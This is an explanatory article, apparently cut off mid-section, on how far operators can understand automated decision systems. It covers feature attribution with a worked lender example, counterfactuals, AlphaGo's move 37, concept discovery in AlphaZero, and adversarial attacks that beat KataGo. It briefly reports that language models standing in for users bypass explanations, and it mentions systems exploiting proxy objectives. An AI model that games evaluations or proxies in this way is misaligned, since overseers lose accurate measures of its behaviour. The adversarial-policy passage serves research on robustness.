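# Whether operators can understand AI systems that allocate resources and make decisions

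## What it means to understand an automated decision

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes facts about a case and returns a decision, or a score or ranking that a person uses to decide. Companies and public bodies use such systems to schedule computing work, offer donor organs to patients, rank job applicants, set hours of home care and score borrowers. People wrote some of these programs rule by rule. Others come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own numerical settings until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. The research field that tries to make these programs understandable is called explainable AI, or interpretability.

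An operator may understand all the outputs of such a system and still not know the rule behind them. Suppose a shop manager uses software to draw up the weekly rota, and it gives a cashier the Saturday closing shift. The manager can check the shift against the cashier's contract and find a sensible reason for it, such as that Saturdays are busy and this cashier is quick. The manager can do the same for the other forty shifts and still not know whether the software keeps new staff off the busy hours, or whether a cashier who once swapped away a Saturday will ever get another. The manager therefore cannot predict next month's rota.

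The Saturday shift is an *action*, one output of the system. In other settings, an action can be a move in a game, a score, a purchase or a refusal. The *strategy* is the general rule or plan that produces the actions over many cases or steps. The *objective* is the quantity that the builders set the system to maximise or minimise, here perhaps the wage bill. The manager is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its output. The cashier is a *decision subject*, the person a decision is about. Knowing the objective is not enough to identify the strategy, because there are many ways to keep a wage bill down, some of them unlawful. Seeing the action is not enough either. People who watched the Go program AlphaGo play move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 could see the move without knowing the plan behind it.

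### Reading, predicting, explaining, judging

"Understanding" a decision can mean at least four things. The manager might read the rule, if the vendor supplies it. They might predict the next rota from experience, without having seen any rule. They might explain afterwards why the cashier got the Saturday shift. Or they might judge whether Saturday was the right shift to give, which requires knowing the shop and employment law as much as the software.

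Prediction is the easiest of these to test. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", and its pilot study measured both accuracy and speed. Participants looked at six groups of animal pictures, such as kinds of fox, and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. They got 87.5% right when they saw a few typical and a few untypical pictures from each group. When they saw all hundred pictures from each group, they got 56% right and took longer. Only four people took part, though, and Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club under the same title, included the number of subjects in a list of questions about it.

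The definition has held up better than the pilot, and researchers now call the property *simulatability*. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model in place of the user. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanation. Even without this problem, a language model passing the test is poor evidence that a caseworker would.

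Someone who can read a rule may still be unable to predict its results, as Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity without knowing what comes next. The objective is to use as few bins as possible. The same problem comes up when jobs arrive at a computing cluster. Herrmann and Pallez studied programs from FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes candidate programs and an evaluator scores them so that the search can build on the best. FunSearch's makers had advertised its programs as tending to be interpretable.

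One of these programs, c14, is a few lines of arithmetic that give every bin a priority. The last step subtracts the neighboring bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez, who are scheduling specialists, could follow each line but couldn't see what the lines did together. So they ran 50,000 items through c14 and compared it, item by item, with an old textbook rule that always picks the emptiest bin in use. If some bin fits the item exactly, c14 uses it. Otherwise it mostly uses the emptiest bin, if that would leave at least about 20 units of space, and opens a new bin if it wouldn't. This makes sense when small items are rare, because a small leftover gap will probably stay empty. The observed threshold, about 21, appears nowhere in the code, and the researchers found it by watching the program run, as they would have if they couldn't read the code.

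A person can follow c14 line by line, so it is *readable*, but it is not *interpretable*, which requires that a person can explain why it produced a given output and predict what would change that output.

People can also predict a system's decisions without being able to explain them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some of the 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what caused the output, rather than only sounding right. Even a bad decision can have a faithful explanation. For example, a lender may truthfully report that it turned an applicant down because of the street they live on, but that doesn't show that the street should have counted.

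### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons an operator may not understand a system: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a vendor withholds the rule to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it, a contract, a law or a court can make the vendor disclose it. If the code is public but a caseworker who has never programmed cannot read it, training can help, as can a colleague who explains it. Neither disclosure nor training solves the problem of complexity, because even an expert with all the code and data cannot follow how the system gets from its inputs to its output.

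The c14 program was hard to understand only because it was complex, since its code was public and its readers were specialists. It also shows that a program can be complex without being large. The rota software may well have all three problems: the vendor may withhold the code, nobody in the shop may be able to read it, and a consultant who can read it may still have to make sense of several million learned numbers.

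Disclosure comes in degrees. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, distinguishes openness about a system's existence and scope, about its decision rules, and about its outputs in individual cases. Many operators have only the outputs. The chapter adds that no single disclosure is enough for learned systems, because they may change over time and may give the same person a different answer next year.

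Different readers also need different explanations. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for methods of explanation, distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what the recipient of an explanation can understand. An engineer may have a full account of the rota model that does not help the cashier understand its decisions.

### Explaining one decision

A *local explanation* accounts for one action, and a *global explanation* accounts for how the system behaves over all its inputs. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) uses lending as an example, where a local explanation covers why one person's application failed and a global explanation covers what information is crucial for getting a loan at all. Operators can answer both questions for some systems because they are *interpretable by design*, meaning their builders limited them to a short list of rules or a points score. For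 other systems, operators mostly rely on *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the decision without changing the system.

The commonest post hoc method is *feature attribution*. A feature is one input, such as income, and an attribution gives each feature a number for its part in a particular output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used version called LIME. Suppose a program has labelled a message as being about atheism. LIME makes many copies of the message with random words deleted, runs them all through the program and notes the results. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and allowing only as many words as a person can take in. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

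$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the real system *f* in the neighbourhood π of the case *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

A local explanation of one action can be very useful because it can expose a bad strategy. The message classifier in the LIME paper scored 94% on texts held back from its training, which would satisfy many operators. But LIME showed that in one case the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. Still, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and they warn that a feature may matter in one case and hardly at all across the rest. To judge a whole model, they propose looking at a varied selection of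 explained cases.

LIME leaves its user to decide how large the neighbourhood should be. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offered a method with firmer mathematical foundations, SHAP. It rests on Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Begin with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far each one moves the score. The answer depends on the order, so average over all orders:

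$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, *v(S)* is the score when only those are known, and φ is the share of feature *i*. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up shares, only this one meets three conditions. The shares and the starting score must sum to the actual score. A missing feature must have a share of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's share must not fall.

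### A worked example

A lender might give 3 points for a steady job, 2 points for a clean payment record, and a further 4 points to applicants who have both. If *a* is 1 for applicants with a steady job and 0 for others, and *b* is 1 for those with a clean record and 0 for others, the score is 3*a* + 2*b* + 4*ab*.

| Steady job (*a*) | Clean record (*b*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 3 |
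| no | yes | 2 |
| yes | yes | 9 |

An applicant with both a job and a clean record scores 9. Each feature's Shapley share is the average of what it adds to the score across the two possible orders, with an absent feature counted as 0. The job adds 3 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, when it takes the score from 2 to 9, so its share is 5. The clean record adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The two shares sum to the applicant's score of 9.

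Suppose the applicant misses a payment. An operator who thinks the clean record is worth its share of 4 points will expect the score to fall from 9 to 5, but it falls by 6, to 3. If the lender accepts anyone with 4 points or more, the operator will predict an approval and the system will refuse. An operator can therefore mispredict the effect of a change even when the local explanation is correct.

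The conflict arises because the 4-point bonus requires both features. Losing the job would remove 7 points and losing the clean record would remove 6. These losses total 13, but the shares must sum to 9, so the shares cannot also equal the losses. Without the bonus, the shares would be 3 and 2, and so would the losses. Real systems usually do have such interactions between features. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that in models that combine many decision trees, a feature may be weak alone and decisive in combination.

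LIME gives a different explanation for the same lender, but not a uniformly better one. If its neighbourhood includes only the applicant and the two people who differ from the applicant by a single feature, the fitted weights are 7 and 6, which are the points the applicant would actually lose without each feature. However, the same weights imply a score of −4 for someone with neither feature, whose real score is 0.

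*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a far more general result. It covers every attribution method, including SHAP, that is complete (the shares sum to the gap between the score and a baseline) and linear (features that do not interact get the shares they would get alone). For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method cannot count on doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output will respond to a change in a feature. For example, a positive share does not mean that raising the feature will raise the score. The proof concerns features that can take many values, so it does not cover the lender above, though that case illustrates the same problem. The theorem does not rule out using attributions for other purposes, but operators and borrowers often want to know what effect a change would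 have.

The shares also depend on a point of comparison that users rarely see. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that anyone who reports shares should state them. In the lender example, if the successful applicant is compared with someone who has a steady job and a missed payment, instead of with someone who has neither a steady job nor a clean record, the clean record gets a share of 6 and the job gets 0, because both people have steady jobs. Yet losing the job would still lower the applicant's score by 7 points. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that made the mistake of treating entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's result.

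When two features tend to rise and fall together, retraining the same model from a different random start can swap their order in the ranking of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a case with 20 retrainings in which SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the other half. SHAP is right about each model, but a lender who saw only one of them might take its ranking for a settled fact about lending, when the order of those two features was due to chance.

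Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of deciding what the question is, then running the system repeatedly on altered cases and looking at the results. In the example above, that means setting *b* to 0 and reading the result, 3. This method needs no theory, but it does require permission to run the system on made-up cases, which a vendor may not grant.

### What would have to change

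A *counterfactual explanation* identifies the values that led to a score and the different values that would have led to another score, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They wanted explanations to help decision subjects understand why the decision came out as it did, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. They argue that none of these aims requires conveying the system's internal logic.

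For a single change, this is the information that the Shapley shares did not supply. An applicant with a steady job and a missed payment scores 3, one point short, and would have scored 9 with a clean record. Often several different changes would be enough, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a range of them, because the applicant may be unable to make the smallest one. Advice to an applicant about what to change also holds only while the lender keeps the same model.

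Counterfactuals have a different limit for the operator. Each one identifies a single point on the boundary between yes and no. An operator who knows that £45,000 would have been enough for this applicant does not know what would be enough for the next one, who has a different job and two children. With enough of these points, an operator could begin to sketch the strategy, which would be much like what Herrmann and Pallez did with c14.

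### Questions to put to every case

The same five questions apply to any actual system. The third is easy to forget, but an explanation that exists only on the vendor's computers doesn't help the person who has to answer for the decision. The table applies the questions to the imaginary rota and the real bin-packing program.

| Question | Shop rota | Bin-packing program c14 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in? | Contracts, availability, past sales | The size of the new item and the free space in every bin |
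| What comes out? | A shift for each employee | The bin that gets the item |
| What does the operator see? | The finished rota | All the code and every placement |
| Can the operator explain an action? | Only with a plausible guess | Yes, by working out the scores |
| Can the operator predict the strategy? | No | Roughly, and only after experiments |

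## Go and chess programs, whose moves are readable and whose plans are not

Board games are a clean test of how much seeing every action helps someone understand a strategy. Chess and Go players can see the whole board, the rules are short, and the record of a game lists every move. Anyone can download some of the strongest programs and run them at home. No vendor is withholding a rule, so for an expert, complexity is the only one of Burrell's three sources of opacity that remains.

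In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A group of stones stays on the board unless the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. There are about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, so no program can examine them all. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. It mastered chess within hours, according to DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*. Other developers have since released free programs of the same type, including KataGo for Go.

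### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which is a large set of learned numbers, with a search. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move, which serves as a list of suggestions. It also returns an estimate of the outcome, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search then tries out continuations. It starts from the current position and follows moves down a growing tree of possibilities. At each position *s* it follows the move *a* for which this sum is highest:

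$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average outcome of the continuations searched so far that begin with the move, and *P* is the probability that the network gave the move. *N(s)* is the number of visits to the position, *N(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network suggested but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

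When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program passes this estimate back up the path, switching its sign at each step because a good result for White is a bad one for Black. This updates the averages and counts, so the next search may take another path. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, the first time only to evaluate it, and *c* is 1.

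| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average outcome | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 30% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 2% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.350 |

The search will try C next, although the network gave it only 2%, because its single try went well. If C keeps averaging 0.25, it will eventually have been tried more often than A, and the program will play it. If the second and third tries go badly, the search will go back to other moves, and a spectator will never know that the program considered C.

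The search also trains the network. After playing games against itself, the program adjusts the network so that its suggestions get closer to the moves the search tried most and its estimates get closer to the actual results. The network can learn to immediately suggest a move that once took a long search to find. An engineer can follow the formula above as easily as Herrmann and Pallez could follow c14. But what the program has learned about chess is stored in the network's numbers, and no single number stands for an instruction such as "attack the king".

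### What a spectator can read

Someone who runs a Go or chess program on a laptop can see its move and check that it is legal. The program also displays its evaluation of the position and the best sequence of moves it has found for both sides. This is more information than most operators get from a commercial system, but it doesn't explain the idea behind the move.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) includes a chess puzzle in which AlphaZero's move is easy to read but its plan is not. On its ninth move AlphaZero, playing White, puts a bishop on g5. Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. It could have gone there directly, so White seems to have wasted a move. A grandmaster who was given the position put the bishop on e3 straight away.

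The purpose of the detour is to draw Black's pawn to h6, which weakens the defences around Black's king. In one line the search examined, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. A reader can see all these moves in the search but still has to work out which ones mattered. The grandmaster did so after seeing the calculations, and called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6".

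### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of a readable move with a hidden plan. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes accounts of it from two people at DeepMind. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, explains that Go players learn from an early age to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake.

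Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching from DeepMind's London office while a colleague who knew both Go and the program explained the moves. The colleague was taken aback and paused. Lanctot recalls that the people in the room, who had built the system and could see the whole board, spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

After the match, Hassabis wrote on Google's blog that, according to the team's data, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. AlphaGo's developers could estimate this because they had first trained its networks to predict human moves. According to Google's pre-match post *AlphaGo*, the networks trained on 30 million moves from human experts' games until they predicted the human move 57% of the time. The figure therefore describes how people play, and many terrible moves would have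 equally low odds. Hassabis gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game.

Hassabis and KataGo's main developer disagree about how good move 37 was. Hassabis calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. In a reply to an online question titled *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's developer writes that stronger modern programs' evaluations change little around that point in the game, and that both players had other moves that were about equally good. Before any search, KataGo's network gives the move a probability of about 25%, which is 2,500 times the chance that DeepMind gave a human of playing it.

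The two accounts are compatible on the facts, because a stone can turn out to be useful a hundred moves later even if another move would have worked as well. But the later programs are better evidence of whether move 37 decided the game than the winning team's memory is.

The developer also doubts that anyone could explain the move in words. The variations that follow it are not complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and players do this by feel. The developer says an explanation in words would probably be "merely curiosity-stopping". If this is right, even an honest and expert operator could have told Lee only that the program played there because the resulting positions tended to win.

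### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

In work published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Schut and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tried to identify such ideas without needing words for them. Earlier work on AlphaZero had mostly checked whether its network contained concepts that chess players already use. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that players do not have and tried to find out whether people could learn them.

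Between input and output, the network turns a position into long lists of numbers. The list at the layer Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 entries. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector *v* whose product with the list *z* is larger when more of the concept is present.

To find one, they take a position and compare the line that the search settled on with weaker lines that it looked at and rejected. They assume that some concept accounts for the choice. Then they look for the vector with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its entries, that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step *t*:

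$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The plus sign marks the chosen line and the minus sign the rejected one. For a plan that works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the L1 norm pushes most entries to zero, so that the vector draws on only a few of the network's numbers. (A vector of nothing but zeros would also satisfy the constraints as written, so a working version has to rule it out, for instance by demanding a margin.)

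Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Vectors for the presence of a particular piece satisfied the constraints in 99% of held-out cases, and vectors for standard strategic themes did so in about 92%. When they shifted the network's internal numbers along the vector for a theme, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme. The improvement suggests that AlphaZero uses this information, which a network can contain without using. They ran this second test only on labelled themes, not on the newly found concepts.

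The researchers searched for vectors representing new concepts only in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This student trained on some of those positions and was tested on others, and the researchers compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. At this stage they discarded 97.6% of the concepts as useless for teaching.

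The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and worked out which directions the network's numbers covered in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more closely than those from human games, however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 or 18 of every thousand original vectors. "Novel" here means that human games represent the concept less well than AlphaZero's games do, not that no player had ever thought of it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old trick.

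Four grandmasters took the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores do not identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
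|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are tiny. Together they went from 13 puzzles right out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player went only from six to seven. The second test used different puzzles, which may have been easier. The student programs had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from an hour with any of AlphaZero's games. Matching AlphaZero is also a narrow measure of learning, since in the last stage the players often mentioned its move in their notes and then chose a different one.

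The training clearly failed to teach one concept, which involved taking space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training. After the training, the grandmaster rejected the correct pawn advance in another puzzle because of a reply that AlphaZero had calculated an answer to.

Even where the teaching worked, it did not produce a rule. The players saw examples and commented on them, and Schut and colleagues afterwards described the concepts by their links to familiar ones such as "space" or "king safety". The scores measure only prediction. The four players were also among the best in the world and had studied chess since childhood, while a caseworker with new software is much further from the system's level.

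### Putting the ideas into words

Another approach is to learn strategies in a readable form from the start, though the strong programs still don't work this way. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) had a program learn chess tactics as logical rules, like a rule for a fork that says to move a piece to a square from which it attacks two others. From 1,297 positions in beginners' games, the program learned rules that imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a low bar. No player has tried to learn from the rules yet.

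Language models can describe a strong program's moves in fluent English, and Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found a way to check whether those descriptions are any good. They ask a language model to explain why one move is better than another using motifs. A motif is a small computer function that takes in a board and returns whether a statement such as "White has a passed pawn" is true or false. A good motif should be true of positions after the better move and false of positions after the worse one.

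An irrelevant detail can pass this test by chance. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two sets perfectly but explains nothing. They therefore add *nearby negatives*, which are boards reached by following the better move for a while and then having the favoured side play a weaker move that loses the advantage. These boards look much like the good ones, and the pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly returns true.

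The test has 100 starting positions from master games. In each, the best move keeps a modest advantage, equal to a winning chance of roughly 57% to 61%, and the alternative loses it. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, supplies the moves and the evaluations. The language model is given four good and four bad positions, and its motifs are then tested on 24 new ones: eight good, eight bad and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

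Eight leading language models did badly, averaging between 3.1% and 17.3% when simply asked for motifs. One motif from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, required a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. It fitted the eight examples but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first has the model build a stock of general motifs. The model proposes each motif as a function, and the program runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions and returns the results to the model. BinProp keeps a motif if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, by more than one percentage point, and does not largely duplicate a better motif. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones. After 100 rounds, BinProp explains a given move by picking the motifs that best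 combine general usefulness with a fit to the case.

All eight models improved. Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 6.2% to 20.5%. The method also helped all eight in Go, where Fable 5 rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

These scores are still low. A function that ignored the board and tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%, since each of its three accuracies would be close to a half. The comparison is a little unfair, because a real feature of the board tends to be true of nearly all of a set of similar positions or of hardly any, and so fails one group completely. Still, it shows that the motifs rarely captured what changed when the advantage disappeared.

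Press and Golubev state that the score measures how well ideas carry over to new positions, not whether they reproduce Stockfish's internal reasoning. BinProp doesn't use the engine's internals, so a motif could score 100% because it captures something true about chess, even if the engine's choice depended on something else. The motifs are post hoc explanations whose faithfulness nobody has tested. That hardly matters to a student of chess, but it would matter to an operator who has to say what caused a decision.

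Fifteen titled players then compared explanations with and without BinProp, without knowing which was which. They preferred the ones with BinProp in 59.9% of 232 responses (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). Since the interval includes 50%, the players may have had no real preference. Two players judging the same question agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts differ on what makes a good explanation of a chess move.

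### Winning programs with unknown weaknesses

People who cannot describe a program's strategy may still trust it because it wins. AlphaGo's match against Lee gave an early reason for caution, because the program won three straight games against one of the best players alive before a fault showed in the fourth. Lee's 78th move in that game, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's, threw the program off and it lost. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing the next day so that they could look for the fault.

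Researchers later found a much larger flaw by deliberately looking for one. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker did not become good at Go, and amateurs could defeat it, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo's evaluation did not reflect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same trick worked on other top Go programs. A strong amateur also used it to beat programs that no professional could expect to beat in a normal game.

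The weakness was therefore quite easy to understand once found. Nobody had found it by watching KataGo win, because ordinary opponents do not play in the way that exposes it, and players who studied its games for ideas had no reason to suspect it.

Repairs have only partly succeeded. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it in repeated rounds against fresh attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some withstood the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Each defence dealt with examples of the problem, but no one could say what general misunderstanding produced them.

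This is the strongest evidence against judging a strategy by its record alone, because a record covers only the situations that have come up. Operators who had only a list of victories couldn't learn that the program misjudged rings of stones until an opponent showed it. They might have noticed sooner if they had been able to state its strategy.

### What players have learned from engines

People have nonetheless learned a great deal from these programs. Chess authors Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games by hand and found that it often pushes the pawn at the edge of the board to h6, where it hems in the enemy king. Any club player can understand and copy that. In Go, Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which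 professionals now study.

Players often copied the programs' moves before they understood them. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes professionals trying an early invasion of the corner that AlphaGo favoured, but it did not clearly bring them consistent wins, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up. An amateur who replied to the question about move 37 writes that some old sequences have vanished from amateur games because "we have been told they are now bad", and that average players lack the skill to see why.

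Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and linked the improvement to more novel moves. Lanctot welcomes this result in the account published by Dharna and colleagues. KataGo's developer thinks the improvement comes more from practice than from any big strategic change, because players can now check every move against a stronger program within seconds and correct their mistakes.

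*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) examines style rather than strength, measuring how entangled positions are in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers used KataGo to estimate how an extra stone at a random point would shift control of each group and each disputed area, then combined the results into one number, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once. Professionals since 2016 have played more entangled games than their predecessors, close to the level of entanglement in games played by the engine Leela Zero.

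The title, however, goes beyond what the data can support. Cerioli and colleagues themselves report that the rise began after 2008 and only peaked in the years after AlphaGo. They point out that its start coincided with earlier programs such as Crazy Stone. But according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, computers had played Go only at amateur level before AlphaGo, so it is hard to see why professionals would have imitated them, and something else probably started the trend. Although professionals have moved towards the engines' style, they don't manage it as well. They still make more mistakes as fights accumulate late in the middle game, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

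### How far the comparison carries

Games differ from hiring and welfare in ways that make players seem better placed than operators. The rules of Go do not change during a game or from year to year. Both sides agree that the objective is to win. The result is known within hours, and anyone can then play another thousand games to check it.

At best, a hiring system's procedure stays the same while the jobs, the applicants and the law change. People can disagree about its objective, because "a good hire" might mean someone who sells more, stays longer or gets on with the manager, and the software can only use whichever of these its builders managed to record. When an objective is only a rough proxy for what people want, as Dharna and colleagues stress, a system can use the kind of inventiveness that produced move 37 to satisfy the proxy. The employer also needs months to learn whether a new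 employee was a good choice, and never learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

The objective is even less clear in welfare. A system that sets hours of home care has to weigh people's needs against each other and against a budget, and no final score shows whether it did so well. Legislators can change the rules at any time. Harm from too few hours may show up much later, in a hospital, where nobody connects it with the decision.

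*Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) concludes from this kind of difference that trust has to come from explanations an expert in the field can follow. It reasons that real-world strategies often cannot be tested on a representative set of cases, and that a good decision may look bad for a long time before it proves right. Three of the five authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company with an interest in winning that trust, and the paper is concerned more with business and military strategy than with hiring or welfare. Its argument also has a gap, since an expert may understand a strategy perfectly and still not know whether it works. But the paper is right that most operators lack the usual excuse for not understanding a Go program, which is that it demonstrably wins.

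In other respects the comparison makes ordinary systems look harder to understand than they are. A plan in Go can run for a hundred moves against an opponent trying to disrupt it. A program that ranks applicants usually takes in a limited number of facts and produces one score, without searching through possible replies. People's trouble understanding move 37 does not prove that such a score cannot be explained, and a vendor who claims it cannot should have to show why. Explanations also matter more for these systems than for AlphaGo, whose team owed Lee Sedol none, because an applicant or a patient may have a right to one.

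The methods that worked best on games are also hard to transfer to other systems, because they relied on a reliable way to judge moves. Schut and colleagues scored grandmasters by comparing their choices with AlphaZero's, and Press and Golubev used Stockfish to sort positions into good and bad before looking for an explanation. Doing the same for a hiring system would require knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

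## Google's data centres: a readable scheduling formula and a learned cooling controller

Running a data centre is more like playing Go than hiring is, because operators can measure the result. Google's engineers can count idle processors and measure the cooling plant's electricity use, and everyone agrees that both numbers should be low. Google has used machine learning on both problems, but people can read only the scheduling rule. That rule, which places computing jobs on machines, is a function of a few lines written by a language model. The cooling system relies on neural networks, whose learned numbers nobody can read as instructions.

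### Placing jobs on machines

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, Google's scheduling program, which runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. A job might be part of an e-mail service or an overnight data analysis, and its owner requests processors and memory for it. Borg finds the machines with enough of both, scores them and puts the job on the one with the best score.

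A machine's processors and memory rarely run out together. If a machine has 12 processors free but no memory, no new job can start there, and the processors are *stranded*. Scheduling is a version of online bin packing in which every item has two sizes. Unlike items in the textbook problem, jobs also finish and leave.

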